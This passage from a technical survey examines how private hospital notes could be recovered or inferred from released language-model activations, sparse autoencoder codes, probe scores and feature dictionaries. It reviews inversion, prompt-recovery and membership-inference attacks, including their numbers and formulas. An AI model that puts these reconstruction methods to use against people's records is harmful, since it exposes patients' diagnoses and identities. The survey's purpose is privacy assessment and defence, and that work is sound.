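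Moderate rounding offered little protection in both studies. von Strauss rounded the activations of Llama 3 and Qwen models and found that no two sampled texts had matching activations at 8 bits. A few pairs matched at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (2025) tested an attack on a system in which several computers each run part of a model and pass activations along. The attack remained highly accurate at 8 bits. At 4 bits its accuracy fell sharply, but so did the quality of the model's output. Coarse rounding therefore seems to make the search for the original text much harder before it gives many texts the same activations. That might be enough protection for a hospital whose researchers can work with coarse activations, at least until someone designs a better attack.

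Noise works differently, because the same text can now produce many different vectors. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that SIPIT still succeeds if the error in each activation is shorter than half the distance Δ between the activations of the two most similar candidate tokens:

‖e‖ < Δ/2

This condition is stricter than an attacker needs. Suppose Δ is 1 and a publisher adds independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each of 768 numbers. The total length of the noise is about 0.1 × √768 = 2.8, far above the limit of 0.5. But most of it points in directions that don't affect the choice between the two candidates. If the attacker picks the nearer one, the chance of a mistake is

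Φ(−Δ/2σ) = Φ(−5)

where σ is the standard deviation and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is about 3 in 10 million. Noise that looks large compared with the differences between tokens can therefore do very little. A publisher who released the same activations several times with fresh noise would weaken the protection further, since an attacker could average the copies.

In the experiments with several computers, the attack in *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* still recovered 87.66% of tokens at a noise level of 0.1. More noise lowered this only slightly but badly damaged the model's output. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) reports a similar trade-off for a defence based on differential privacy. The paper's attack still recovered text very similar in meaning to the original when the defence had significantly degraded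 the model's results.

Noise worked much better against Vec2Text. When Morris and colleagues added noise at a level of 0.01 to embeddings, the attack's BLEU score fell to 13% of its original value, while the embeddings became only about 2% worse for search. One vector for a whole passage gives the attacker much less information than a vector for every token. However, this result doesn't guarantee protection, because Morris and colleagues had not trained the attack on noisy embeddings, and they note that doing so might improve it.

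Two texts can't be told apart if their vectors differ only in numbers that have been left out. Skapars and colleagues measured the effect of keeping only the highest of the roughly 50,000 next-token scores from TinyStories-33M, a small model with the same vocabulary as GPT-2. The table shows how many inputs of one to three random tokens SODA recovered exactly.

| Scores kept at each position | Scores for 1 output token | Scores for 25 output tokens |
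|---|---|---|
| None, only the output text | 0.7% | 14.8% |
| Highest 1 | 1.6% | 43.8% |
| Highest 10 | 34.7% | 90.8% |
| Highest 100 | 91.8% | 94.9% |
| All 50,257 | 99.9% | 96.2% |

The highest 100 scores are only 0.2% of the list, but they were nearly as useful to the attacker as the full list. Keeping only the top ten was much safer when the attacker saw the scores for one output token, but not when the attacker saw them for 25. Recovery rates would be much lower for whole sentences, since SODA performs poorly on longer inputs even with every score. Sparse feature codes also keep only a few numbers per token, although a trained encoder chooses which ones.

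### The input is not the training data

All these attacks recover the text that someone ran through the model to produce the vectors, whether or not the model was trained on it. SIPIT recovered random token sequences that were almost certainly not in anyone's training data, and it would work equally well on a note a doctor wrote after the hospital finished training its model.

SIPIT cannot recover a patient's note from the model's weights, even if the note was in the training data, because the attacker has no activation of that note to match. Injectivity does not rule out a leak from the weights, but finding one takes a different method, such as prompting the model about particular patients, as Ronaghi and colleagues did. Tragoudaras and colleagues also needed a separate test to look for traces of an embedding model's training data.

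In 2024 the Hamburg Data Protection Commissioner argued that a language model's weights are not personal data, because training turns the original records into abstract mathematical representations. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that this argument covers training data but not the activations of a user's text. They want stored or transmitted activations to fall under the same data-protection rules as the text itself.

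If the hospital gave researchers every token's activations and the fine-tuned model, that would be close to giving them the notes. If they had only the public model that the hospital started from, they would compute slightly different activations, and the differences would act like noise. The encoder and decoder weights of a feature dictionary include no activations from any particular note, so SIPIT can't be applied to them. A per-document feature code comes from one note, but it contains much less information than the activations.

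## Recovering text from sparse feature codes and probe scores

Feature codes look much safer to share than activations because they leave out so much. Their safety depends largely on how the hospital groups them. It could release a note's codes token by token, in order, average them over the whole note into a bag of features, or release only a probe's score.

Nobody seems to have published a direct attack on the sparse autoencoder codes of a language model. But several attacks use very similar signals, and some recover text almost perfectly when they have a signal for each token.

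### The capacity of a code

The sparse autoencoder in *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) has 82,944 features, of which 64 are active on each token. There are about 2⁷⁵⁰ ways to choose 64 features from 82,944, so the list of active features can hold up to about 750 bits, even without their strengths. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes only 17 bits.

The true amount is lower than 750 bits because many combinations of features never occur. But it would have to be more than 40 times lower before the code had too few bits to identify the token. Sparsity therefore doesn't make a code too small to reveal the text.

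### From a code back to the words

An attacker would naturally start by multiplying the code by the decoder, x̂ = Df + c, to get an approximate activation. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) feeds such approximations into the later layers of the model to get its predictions, and an attacker could do the same. The attacker could also apply an inversion attack like SIPIT to x̂, but the missing residual would act like noise. This might hardly matter with a dictionary as accurate as Antal and colleagues', but with one that loses as much as Templeton and colleagues' could, the error could easily be larger than the difference between two similar tokens.

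An attacker who has the model and the encoder can avoid this problem by running SIPIT's token-by-token search on codes instead of activations. The residual no longer matters because the true token produces the released code, apart from tiny rounding differences. If several tokens match, a language model can choose the most likely one.

An attacker without the weights could train a model to turn codes into text, given enough examples of texts paired with their codes. A website like Neuronpedia could supply these examples. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) describes a suitable design that works on activations, in which a small network converts the activation into a few artificial tokens and a language model generates the text from them. The design would need little change to take a feature code instead.

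In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026), De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues trained a model by rewarding it for writing text whose activation points in the same direction as a given activation. The model's first attempts reached an average similarity of 0.80, where 1 means the same direction, compared with 0.60 for the best match in a corpus of 10 million tokens. This training goal favours texts that have a similar effect on the model, so a note with the right illness and the wrong name might score well.

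### Text from on/off signals

In *SparSEEty*, Jo, Park and colleagues (2026) searched for matching tokens using a much smaller signal than a feature code. For each token, they knew only whether each of 100 neurons in the model's first layer was active. They tried possible next tokens from most to least probable under the same model, and took the first one that produced the known pattern. The reconstructed text had a BLEU score above 0.95 out of 1 for all five models and all five datasets, one of which was medical.

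A neuron that is rarely active gives little information by itself. OPT-6.7b had the sparsest activity of the models tested. Its average neuron was active on about 1.5% of tokens, so knowing whether one is active gives only about 0.11 bits. Near-perfect recovery took at least 80 neurons from this model, while 30 were enough for the others. Jo and colleagues chose the neurons that together best distinguished tokens, whereas 100 neurons picked at random from OPT-6.7b gave a BLEU below 0.1. Sparse autoencoder features are active much less often than these neurons, but a hospital that released full codes would give the attacker all of them.

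With fewer neurons, some mistakes were in details that a language model cannot guess. With 40 neurons, "19 April 1984" became "19 April 2001", and with 30, "November" became "September" in the date of a visit. Releasing only some features could therefore hide some dates and numbers while revealing nearly everything else.

Keeping the fine-tuned model private helped little. The attacker lacked the small set of extra weights trained for the victim's model and used the public version instead. Reconstruction still reached a BLEU of at least 0.98 with 200 neurons for four of the five models, and 0.91 with 400 neurons for OPT-6.7b. However, the fine-tuning was light, and a hospital that retrained every layer might change the patterns more.

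Features from later layers are less tied to single tokens, so recovering the exact word from them could be harder than from first-layer neurons. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, tested a signal that covers the whole model. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. The model they attacked chooses 4 of 32 experts in each of its 24 layers. The list of choices for one token can therefore hold at most

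24 · log₂ C(32, 4) ≈ 363 bits

where C(32, 4) is the number of ways to choose 4 experts from 32. When Nuriyev and Kulp measured how often each combination occurred, the limit fell to 206 bits.

A network trained to predict each token from its own list of experts got 63.1% of tokens right. A second network, given the lists for all 32 tokens of a passage together, got 91.2% right. Neighbouring words resolved most of the ambiguity, as they did in the reconstruction of text from word counts. Neither network needed the model's weights, but training the second one took 100 million tokens of text with their expert lists. Replacing some experts in the lists with random ones lowered the accuracy but did not prevent recovery. The test covered only short passages and used all 24 layers, whereas a feature code normally comes from one layer.

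### Active features without their strengths

Publishing only which features were active, without their strengths, would probably do little to protect a hospital's notes, since neither of the two attacks on text used strengths. *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference* (Hoefler, Mueller and Samek, 2026) compares the two parts of a sparse activation directly, but for images rather than text.

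They split an image-recognition network in two, as if a phone ran the first half and a server ran the second. The phone sent only the largest 5% of the numbers in its activation, with their positions. One attacker had only the network, and adjusted a trial image until its activation matched what the phone had sent. The other attacker also had similar images, and used them to train a decoder that turns activations into pictures. Similarity in the table is SSIM, a standard measure that equals 1 for identical images. The last column shows how often the right person, out of 211, was identified from the second attacker's picture of a face.

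| What the phone sends | Similarity, network only | Similarity, trained decoder | Right person, trained decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full activation | 0.436 | 0.559 | 38.4% |
| Largest 5%, with positions | 0.213 | 0.435 | 24.9% |
| Positions only | 0.059 | 0.428 | 24.5% |
| Positions shuffled in blocks | 0.061 | 0.295 | 1.1% |
| True values at random positions | 0.038 | 0.145 | 1.1% |
| Random positions only | 0.036 | 0.142 | 0.6% |

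The positions alone were almost as useful to the trained decoder as the positions and values together. Moving the true values to random positions removed nearly everything it could recover. Hoefler and colleagues built two larger attackers designed for unordered lists of numbers to check whether the decoder was simply bad at using values without their positions, but these did no better than guessing the average image. The decoder was also not just memorising faces, since it still led to the right person 20.8% of the time when it had never seen any of the 211 people, compared with 0.5% by chance.

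These numbers don't carry over directly to text. A position in an image network identifies both a visual pattern and a place in the picture, while a feature code has no equivalent of the place. But the patterns were essential for images too. Mixing up the patterns while keeping the places lowered similarity to 0.136, about the same as for random positions.

The attacker with only the network did very badly on positions, yet Jo and colleagues succeeded with only the model and on/off patterns. Text is easier to search for because an attacker can test complete tokens one at a time. An image has no short list of candidates, so the attacker has to improve it gradually, and an on/off pattern gives little guidance about how to change it. Jo and colleagues rejected gradual adjustment for text for this reason. A hospital that tested its codes only with that method could wrongly conclude that they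 were safe.

### A bag of features

Averaging the codes over a note rules out the token-by-token search, but the average code still leads to an approximate average activation. The decoder only adds up directions, so decoding the average code gives the average of the decoded activations:

x̄ ≈ D f̄ + c

where the bars stand for averages over all the tokens. An attacker could train a method like Vec2Text, which can work from averaged vectors, on x̄. It would probably do much worse on a full hospital note than on a short passage, as Vec2Text does on longer texts.

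Recording only whether each feature was active anywhere in the note would prevent this attack, because the attacker could no longer calculate the average. But the list of active features would still work much like a list of words. *Latent Terms* (2026), for example, uses sparse autoencoder features from search models as the vocabulary for BM25, a standard formula for searching documents by their words.

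A bag of features can hide more or less than a bag of words, depending on the features. If one feature responds to any close relative, the code may not show whether the note mentions a mother or a sister. But if another responds only to a positive test in a mother, it shows that the mother tested positive, which the bag of words for the obstetric sentence does not.

SPLADE, a search method, produces vectors that are even easier to read. *CASPER* (2025) gives the formula for the weight of vocabulary word j:

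wⱼ = maxᵢ log(1 + ReLU(wᵢⱼ))

Here wᵢⱼ is the importance the model assigns to word j at token i, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry in the vector corresponds to a named word, so anyone can read the vector as a weighted word list. Taking the maximum discards word order and word counts. The list can also include related words that never appeared in the text, such as "insulin" for a note about diabetes. No published attack seems to have rebuilt text from SPLADE vectors, but an attacker could start with the methods for word lists without counts.

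An attacker who wants to infer an attribute may not need to reconstruct the text, because the feature labels can reveal the topic. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) examined the features active as a model began to answer questions on subjects that the Chinese government censors. Two features related to protests were active for a question about how people remember 4 June 1989. Before writing the feature explanations, the researchers removed passages with keywords on such subjects from the text they used, so the explanations did not simply repeat those passages.

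Activations can also reveal facts that a reader of the text would miss. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used English essays by native speakers of nine other languages. The researchers had one model write descriptions of four to eight activations from each essay, then asked a second model for the writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, the second model was more accurate with the descriptions than with the essay itself. These were full activations rather than sparse codes, but a sparse code might preserve some of the same clues.

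### An experiment on real feature codes

A direct test would not be hard to run. Researchers could use a public model with a public dictionary and write a few hundred realistic notes that no model has seen. They would prepare four versions of each note's codes: ordered codes with strengths, ordered codes without strengths, an average code, and a list of features active anywhere in the note. One attacker would test candidate tokens with the model and encoder, and another would train a decoder on public texts. Researchers could then repeat the test with a fine-tuned copy of the model that the attackers don't have, which would be closer to the hospital's situation.

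The controls could follow those of Hoefler and colleagues. Moving the strengths to randomly chosen features would show how much the attacker can recover from the strengths alone. Giving the attacker another note's code would show how much it can guess without the right one, and giving it the full activations would provide an upper reference point.

The recovery rate depends on which notes are tested as well as on the attack. *LLM-Attack Suite* (2026) reports that the same inversion attack recovered every token of clinical notes made from templates, but only 63% of Wikipedia text. A trivial guess got 2.6% of the Wikipedia tokens right and 20.3% of the tokens in a collection of computer code, so raw recovery rates can be misleading. Researchers should score names, numbers, negations and diagnoses separately, and test notes of several lengths.

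Privacy tests of feature codes should include an attack that infers a sensitive attribute without reconstructing the text. *Pointing the Way, Hiding the Destination* (2026) describes one for compact codes used in private search. The attacker collects codes from people whose sensitive attribute is known, trains a classifier on them, and applies it to the victim's code. If this worked on pooled feature codes, an attacker could learn someone's diagnosis even if nobody could recover a single sentence.

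### The arithmetic of probe scores

Probe scores are the only summaries in this group that can be too small to identify a long note. Suppose the hospital runs 100 probes on a 300-word note and stores each score in 8 bits, for at most 800 bits in total. If the note contains 10 bits per word, twice the round figure for English to allow for names, numbers and abbreviations, it contains about 3,000 bits. At least 2,200 bits would remain unknown on average, so no attack could reliably recover an arbitrary note from these scores. Even at 5 bits per word, the note would contain 1,500 bits, nearly twice the scores' maximum.

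This limit applies only when the attacker has no better information about the note. If the attacker knows that it is one of 1,000 notes, identifying it takes only 10 bits, and two or three scores could be enough. A note made mostly from a template may also contain far fewer than 800 bits.

Publishing the scores of an accurate diagnosis probe discloses patients' diagnoses, even if the scores carry little information on average. If 1 in 200 patients has HIV, the yes-or-no answer to "does this patient have HIV?" carries only 0.045 bits on average, because it is nearly always no. But for a patient who does have HIV, that answer reveals the diagnosis the hospital was supposed to protect.

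### When many scores add up to an activation

The 800-bit limit also disappears as the number of probes grows. A linear probe's score is a weighted sum of the activation's entries plus a constant. GPT-2 Small's activations have 768 entries, so an attacker who knows 768 independent probes and their exact scores on one activation can solve for the whole activation.

A language model's scores for possible next tokens have a similar structure. GPT-2 Small computes more than 50,000 of them from one such activation. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) uses this redundancy to compress the scores before training a model to recover hidden prompts from them.

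Sparsity can reduce the number of scores an attacker needs. Suppose a dictionary has 1,000 features and only one is active at a time. The hospital publishes the sum of the strengths, which is 3, and the sum of each strength multiplied by its feature's number, which is 1,251. Since 1,251 / 3 = 417, the attacker knows that feature 417 is active with strength 3. Two numbers are enough to work out all 1,000 strengths because 999 of them are zero.

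Compressed sensing extends this idea to vectors with several nonzero entries. Let α be a vector with at most s of them, and let A be the matrix that turns it into the published numbers. The main requirement, called the restricted isometry property, is that A roughly preserves the length of every such vector:

(1 − δ)‖α‖² ≤ ‖Aα‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖α‖²

If this holds for vectors with up to 2s nonzero entries and δ is small enough, two different sparse vectors cannot give the same published numbers. An attacker can then look for the sparsest vector that fits those numbers. Searching all combinations would take far too long, so a standard method, Lasso, instead penalises the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The number of measurements needed grows roughly with s log(d/s), where d is the length of the vector. For 64 active features out of 82,944, this is about 460, multiplied by a constant that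 depends on the measurements.

*ARES* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses compressed sensing to attack federated learning. A malicious server sends each participant a model with specially chosen weights. The first-layer weights are random, which satisfies the requirement for compressed sensing with high probability. The server works out the activations from the gradients that participants return, then uses Lasso to find the sparsest description of a training example that would produce each activation.

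The attack relies on images having sparse descriptions in terms of simple wave patterns. On batches of 32 photographs, Gong and colleagues reached a quality score of 105 decibels (higher is better), compared with 19 for the best earlier attack they tested. For text, they learned a sparse description from the model's public token vectors. In a small test on Wikipedia text, the attack was 5.76% more accurate than an earlier one for batches of 32 and 15.71% more accurate for batches of 64.

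They give a bound on the error that grows roughly in proportion to

(σ√(s log(d/s)) + η) / √m + |μ − 1| · ‖α‖

where m is the number of useful measurements, σ and η measure how far the network departs from a linear function, and μ is the strength of its linear part. More measurements and sparser data reduce the first term, while the second depends on how well a linear function describes the network.

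A hospital's probes would be harder to exploit this way. Probes trained to detect related illnesses might overlap heavily, and features that point in nearly the same direction are hard to tell apart. The autoencoder's residual and any rounding of the scores also add noise. Ordinary networks are also much less linear than the attack requires. With random weights in every layer, the linear approximation broke down in networks with two or more layers, so the malicious server had to make the later layers pass their inputs through unchanged. Still, a hospital that plans to release hundreds of scores per note should assess the privacy risk of the whole set, since the protection of a single score doesn't extend to all of them together.

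### Attacks guided by a classifier

Attackers can also use a classifier's scores to guide a language model. Zhang, Hidano and Koushanfar (2022), in *Text Revealer*, did this to try to recover the private training data of classifiers that predict the emotion in a short text or the star rating of a Yelp review. They trained GPT-2 on public texts of the same kind and started it with common phrases. As it generated text, they adjusted its internal state to make the classifier more confident in a chosen label.

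The generated reviews contained 84.3% of the private reviews' tokens, excluding very common words, while GPT-2 without guidance from the classifier reached 73.2%. For the short emotional texts, the figures were 67.8% with guidance and 59.4% without. Most of the recovered words therefore came from general patterns in how people write such texts.

One private review began "The Parlor has one of the best atmospheres in Phoenix!" The attack produced "The Parlor has soo, the best Mexican restaurants in Phoenix Palace!" The restaurant and the city are right, but GPT-2 could have learned both from public reviews of the same restaurant, because Zhang and colleagues split one collection of reviews at random into public and private parts. They also chose their examples for the longest overlaps with private texts.

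Even the improvement over unguided text may not come from leaked training data. A classifier trained on entirely different reviews would also steer GPT-2 towards words typical of angry or delighted customers, and the experiment did not include one for comparison. Someone with only a published score for a hospital note could use the same method to generate notes with that score. Those notes would probably describe the right kind of illness in a fictional patient.

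## What a published feature dictionary reveals about training data

The hospital does not plan to release feature codes for individual notes, so an outsider would have no code to turn back into text. But other parts of the dictionary also come from the notes, and some can contain word-for-word text from them.

### Top-activating snippets

A top-activating snippet is a passage copied from the corpus, so an outsider can read it directly. If the hospital built its feature pages from real notes, every snippet would be part of a patient's record. Software could remove the names first, but a relative might still recognise an odd phrase and learn what else the passage contains.

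The snippets can be a tiny share of the text and still involve a large share of the patients. If the hospital publishes 4,000 features, with 20 snippets per feature and 100 tokens per snippet, it releases 80,000 snippets containing 8 million tokens. That is less than 1% of Ronaghi and colleagues' collection, which contains roughly 980 million tokens. But the collection covers only 26,948 patients, so there would be about three snippets per patient on average. In practice, some patients would have dozens and others none.

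Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) studied a similar kind of release in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*. Some tools explain a classifier's decision by showing the training records that influenced it most. Shokri and colleagues requested an explanation for every training record and checked whether the explanation included that record. The table gives the share of records revealed in this way.

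| Records | Share of the dataset | 1 record shown | 5 records shown | 10 records shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hospital records | 100% | 33% | 63% | 75% |
| Hospital patients up to age 10 | 0.2% | 61% | 100% | 100% |
| All images of dogs and fish | 100% | 16% | 24% | 28% |
| Images with birds | 0.6% | 64% | 84% | 86% |
| All income records | 100% | 10% | 21% | 28% |
| Income records of people aged 10 to 20 | 5% | 0% | 1% | 1% |

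Unusual records were often the most exposed, although the figures for young children come from only about four children in each run. Rarity alone does not explain the pattern. Young people were a small minority in the income data but were very safe, probably because almost all of them had low incomes, so the classifier did not need to learn about them individually.

Shokri and colleagues also tried to extract whole datasets with carefully chosen queries. They recovered 1,790 of the 1,800 dog and fish images, but only 4% to 5% of the hospital and income records. The attack can recover roughly as many records as there are numbers describing each one. Each image was described by 2,048 numbers, and each record in the other two datasets by little more than 100. Random queries did badly even on the images, because they kept returning the same few unusual records.

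These rates do not carry over directly to a feature dictionary, which shows the passages where a feature is strongest rather than the records that most influenced a decision. But both methods select extreme cases. If the hospital's features behave similarly, the patients with the strangest notes, who are also the easiest to identify, will appear on the most pages.

### Labels

A language model usually writes each label from the feature's top snippets, so the label can repeat anything in them. If all 20 of a feature's top snippets come from the notes of one patient who has had hundreds of dialysis sessions, the label might be "dialysis notes for Maria Lopez". Instructing the model to leave out names would help, but a label like "twins born after the mother's heart transplant" could still identify a family. Hiding the snippets is therefore not enough if the labels are published. Antal and colleagues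 avoided this problem by writing labels from aggregate statistics.

The list of labels can also reveal something about the data even if each label is harmless. *Membership Inference Attacks and Privacy in Topic Modeling* (Manzonelli, Zhang and Vadhan, 2024) makes this point about topic models, which sort the words of a corpus into themes. Many privacy methods add noise to a topic model's numbers but publish its vocabulary unchanged. If the corpus were a single document, the vocabulary would list every word in it, however noisy the numbers were. Similarly, a feature labelled with an extremely rare disease suggests that someone in the hospital's data has it, however the hospital alters the statistics beside the label.

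### Activation frequencies and co-activation counts

An activation frequency is much like a word count for the whole corpus, with features in place of words. A co-activation count is like a count of how often two words occur in the same sentence or document. Neither includes the order of the features, so an attacker cannot chain features together as Gallé and Tealdi did with n-grams. If the hospital published how often one feature follows another on the next token, it would be releasing bigram counts of features, and the same methods would apply.

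Small counts are a more immediate danger. Suppose one feature detects a rare surname and is active in four notes, and another detects positive HIV tests. If both are active in those four notes, a reader can work out from the published counts that everyone with that surname in the data has a note that mentions a positive test.

Frequencies calculated from many people's data can also reveal whose data was included. Shokri and colleagues cite a 2008 attack by Homer and colleagues that inferred membership from aggregated genetic data. Each person's data pulls a published average slightly towards their own values. An attacker may learn a lot about a particular person by combining thousands of these averages, even though each one reveals almost nothing.

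A simplified calculation shows when this would threaten the hospital's patients. Suppose the hospital publishes the frequencies of m features over n notes. The features are independent of each other, and the attacker knows exactly how common each one is in notes generally. The attacker has a patient's note and can compute its features. For each feature k, let zₖ be how far the note is above or below the general average, in standard deviations, and let z̄ₖ be the same for the published average. The attacker calculates

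T = Σ z̄ₖ zₖ

If the note was not in the data, T averages zero. If it was, T averages m/n, because the note itself contributed 1/n of each published average. In both cases, T varies randomly with a standard deviation of about √(m/n). The two cases are therefore √(m/n) standard deviations apart, which gives

AUC ≈ Φ(√(m/2n))

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. With 4,000 features and Ronaghi and colleagues' 378,035 notes, the AUC is 0.53, hardly better than guessing. With 4,000 features and 400 notes, it is 0.99.

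Co-activation counts are much riskier, because 4,000 features form about 8 million pairs. If we treat the pairs as independent too, the AUC exceeds 0.99 even with 378,035 notes. A real attack would do worse, perhaps far worse, because many features overlap in meaning, most pairs never occur together, and nobody knows accurately how common each pair is in general. Still, a hospital that is comfortable publishing feature frequencies may not be able to publish pair counts safely.

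### How private notes affect the weights

Private text can reach a dictionary's weights in two ways. First, the model learns from the notes, which changes its activations on every text, and the autoencoder then fits those activations. Second, the hospital may run the notes through the model to produce the activations on which it trains the autoencoder. The two can occur separately:

| Model | Text used to train the dictionary | How the notes affect the weights |
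|---|---|---|
| Public | Public | Not at all |
| Public | Hospital notes | Through the dictionary's own training |
| Fine-tuned on the notes | Public | Through the model |
| Fine-tuned on the notes | Hospital notes | Both ways |

*Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* tracked models with 1.4 billion to 70 billion parameters during fine-tuning and found that verbatim memorisation rose dramatically in the first few passes through the data, often well before the models reached their best performance. If a hospital fine-tuned a model on patients' notes and stopped when it performed best, the model could already have memorised the notes.

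It is not known how much of this memorised text passes from the model to a dictionary trained on public text. The autoencoder is not trained on the notes. It learns directions that describe how the fine-tuned model processes public text such as news articles, and most of what the model has learned about one patient will not affect that processing.

A dictionary trained on the notes can reveal information about them even if the language model never saw them. A forum post about sparse autoencoders, *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features …*, gives a hypothetical example in which someone trains a sparse autoencoder on a language model's activations for text that includes Wikipedia, which the model has never seen. According to the post, the autoencoder should still find a feature for Wikipedia's citation format, because such a feature helps compress the activations. By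 the same reasoning, a dictionary for an entirely public model could contain a feature for one clinic's note template if the hospital trained the dictionary on that clinic's notes.

The hospital may not need to train a new dictionary. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on six public models and applied them to versions of those models fine-tuned for chat. Reconstruction was only 7% to 9% worse. They conclude that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features are active and adds few new ones. If this also holds for medical notes, the hospital could use an existing public dictionary, whose weights contain nothing about its patients. The researchers might miss some specialised features, since a hospital's abbreviations differ more from ordinary web text than chat does.

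Statistics from a public dictionary could still leak information about a model's training. On tokens where the original and chat models had clearly different activations, Galichin and colleagues found that only 10% to 50% of the active features were the same in both. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, also reports that feature codes diverge significantly after fine-tuning, although the activations stay very similar overall. Activation frequencies computed with the fine-tuned model therefore reflect its training, even if the dictionary and the text used to compute the frequencies are both public.

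### Random seeds and partly random dictionaries

Training an autoencoder starts from random numbers, and a different start can give different features from the same data. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) cites Paulo and Belrose, among others, for the finding that features are highly sensitive to this starting point. This gives patients some accidental protection, because if two dictionaries trained on the same notes differ substantially, an attacker will find it hard to tell whether a small difference comes from one patient's notes or from chance.

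The hospital could easily lose this protection by publishing its code and random seed, as researchers often do so that others can repeat their work. An attacker who has both can train comparison dictionaries from the same starting point, which removes much of the random variation. Korznikov and colleagues observed that decoder directions tend to stay close to their starting values, so an attacker who knew those values could subtract them and examine only what training had changed.

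Variation between seeds makes snippets more dangerous. If the hospital trains five dictionaries with different seeds and publishes all of them, their features will have different top passages, so readers will see more of the notes.

Korznikov and colleagues' own experiments also raise the question of whether features have to be meaningful at all. They trained three kinds of partly random dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. One kept the decoder's directions fixed at random values, another did the same with the encoder's, and a third let each decoder direction move only a little from its random start. These dictionaries did nearly as well as normal ones on standard tests, scoring 0.87 compared with 0.90 for interpretability and 0.69 compared with 0.72 for detecting specific concepts.

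For privacy, it hardly matters whether a feature corresponds to something real in the model. A feature with a random direction still has top-activating snippets, and they are still copied from somebody's notes. A dictionary's scores on these tests, high or low, therefore don't show that it is safe. The results also suggest a partial defence. If a decoder's directions are fixed at random, they contain no information about patients, so the hospital could publish them freely. The encoder would still have learned from the notes, and none of the three versions kept both the encoder and the decoder fixed.

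Another of their experiments is more reassuring. They created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some active on about 6% of examples and others on only 3 in a million, and tested whether four types of sparse autoencoder could find them. All four explained 71% of the variance, but three found only 7% to 9% of the features and the best found 43%. The autoencoders found almost exclusively the most frequent features.

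A feature for one patient would normally be extremely rare. Ronaghi and colleagues' patients have an average of 14 notes each. If each note mentions the patient's surname five times, the surname makes up 70 of 980 million tokens, or about 7 in 100 million. This is roughly 45 times rarer than the rarest features in the artificial test, so a large dictionary of this collection probably wouldn't contain a feature for an average patient. (A common surname would appear more often, but it wouldn't identify anyone.) The risk is much higher at a small clinic. If a clinic has 1,000 notes of the same length and 100 of them are about one patient, that patient's surname makes up about 200 in every million tokens.

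### Experiments on fine-tuned models

*The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* (2026) tested whether the residual, the part of an activation that a sparse autoencoder does not reproduce, contains evidence that a document was in the fine-tuning data. The study trained separate membership detectors on the residual and on the reproduced part. In controlled tests on Pythia, a family of public models, detection was weaker from the reproduced part than from the full activation, and the residual contained much of the missing evidence. The residual gave better detection than the reproduced part in all ten combinations of model and autoencoder tested, which covered six model families. Differences in document length or vocabulary did not explain the result.

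The experiment does not show that a dictionary's weights reveal membership, because the detectors need the fine-tuned model's activations for the document in question. Someone who has only the published dictionary has neither those activations nor the residuals. If anything, the experiment suggests that the features preserve less evidence of membership than the model does. This is a bigger problem for anyone trying to make a model safe by editing its features, because the evidence in the residual remains. The residual also matters for what a model writes. Engels et al. (2025), in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that part of the residual accounts for a proportional share of the damage to the model's predictions when the autoencoder's output replaces the true activations.

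Editing features can still stop a model from repeating personal data. In *PrivacyScalpel*, Frikha, Ar Razi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 2 7B on the Enron e-mails and prompted them with phrases such as "The email address of Karen Arnold is". They used 1,538 passages to find the features most active on e-mail addresses, then turned those features off or pushed them away from e-mail addresses as the model wrote. The share of addresses that leaked fell from 5.15% to as low as 0.0%, and the model kept more than 99.4% of its performance on other tasks.

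These features respond to e-mail addresses in general, so the address itself is probably stored elsewhere in the model. A reader of the dictionary would learn only that the model has such features. But someone who also had the model could use the labels to find and strengthen them, which might make the model leak more.

A dictionary can also help an outsider find out what kind of text a model learned from. In *CANARY*, Parekh (2026) fine-tuned a small public model on medical advice, a small share of which was harmful. The method runs the original and fine-tuned models on 10 to 30 prompts and takes the difference between their activations. It passes this difference through a dictionary trained on the original model, removes features related to writing style and measures what is left. When 1% of the examples were harmful, it distinguished the contaminated models from clean ones with an AUC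 of 1.000. A method based on the models' output found nothing until the share reached 7.5%.

CANARY detects a type of content, not individual records. It did no better than chance at detecting harmless legal text or random tokens, so it probably would not detect ordinary medical notes. But it used a dictionary trained only on the original model, so even a dictionary that contains nothing about the hospital's notes can help someone examine a model that contains information about them.

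Some fine-tuning leaves a trace strong enough for an outsider to learn about the training data without a feature dictionary. Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 models fine-tuned on narrow subjects. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 samples of ordinary text and averaged the difference between their activations on the first five tokens. When they added a multiple of this average to the fine-tuned model's activations, it wrote text resembling its training data. When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, a model trained on risky financial advice wrote "High-growth stocks help you earn big".

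Minder and colleagues then asked an AI agent to work out what each model had learned. An agent given the activation differences was more than twice as good at identifying the general subject as agents that could only send prompts, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. The trace seems to come from what all the training examples have in common, and mixing in ordinary text during fine-tuning mostly removed it. For the hospital, the common element would be that the texts are medical notes, a fact the researchers intend to announce anyway. But it would be a serious leak if the notes all came from an addiction clinic and the hospital had not disclosed this.

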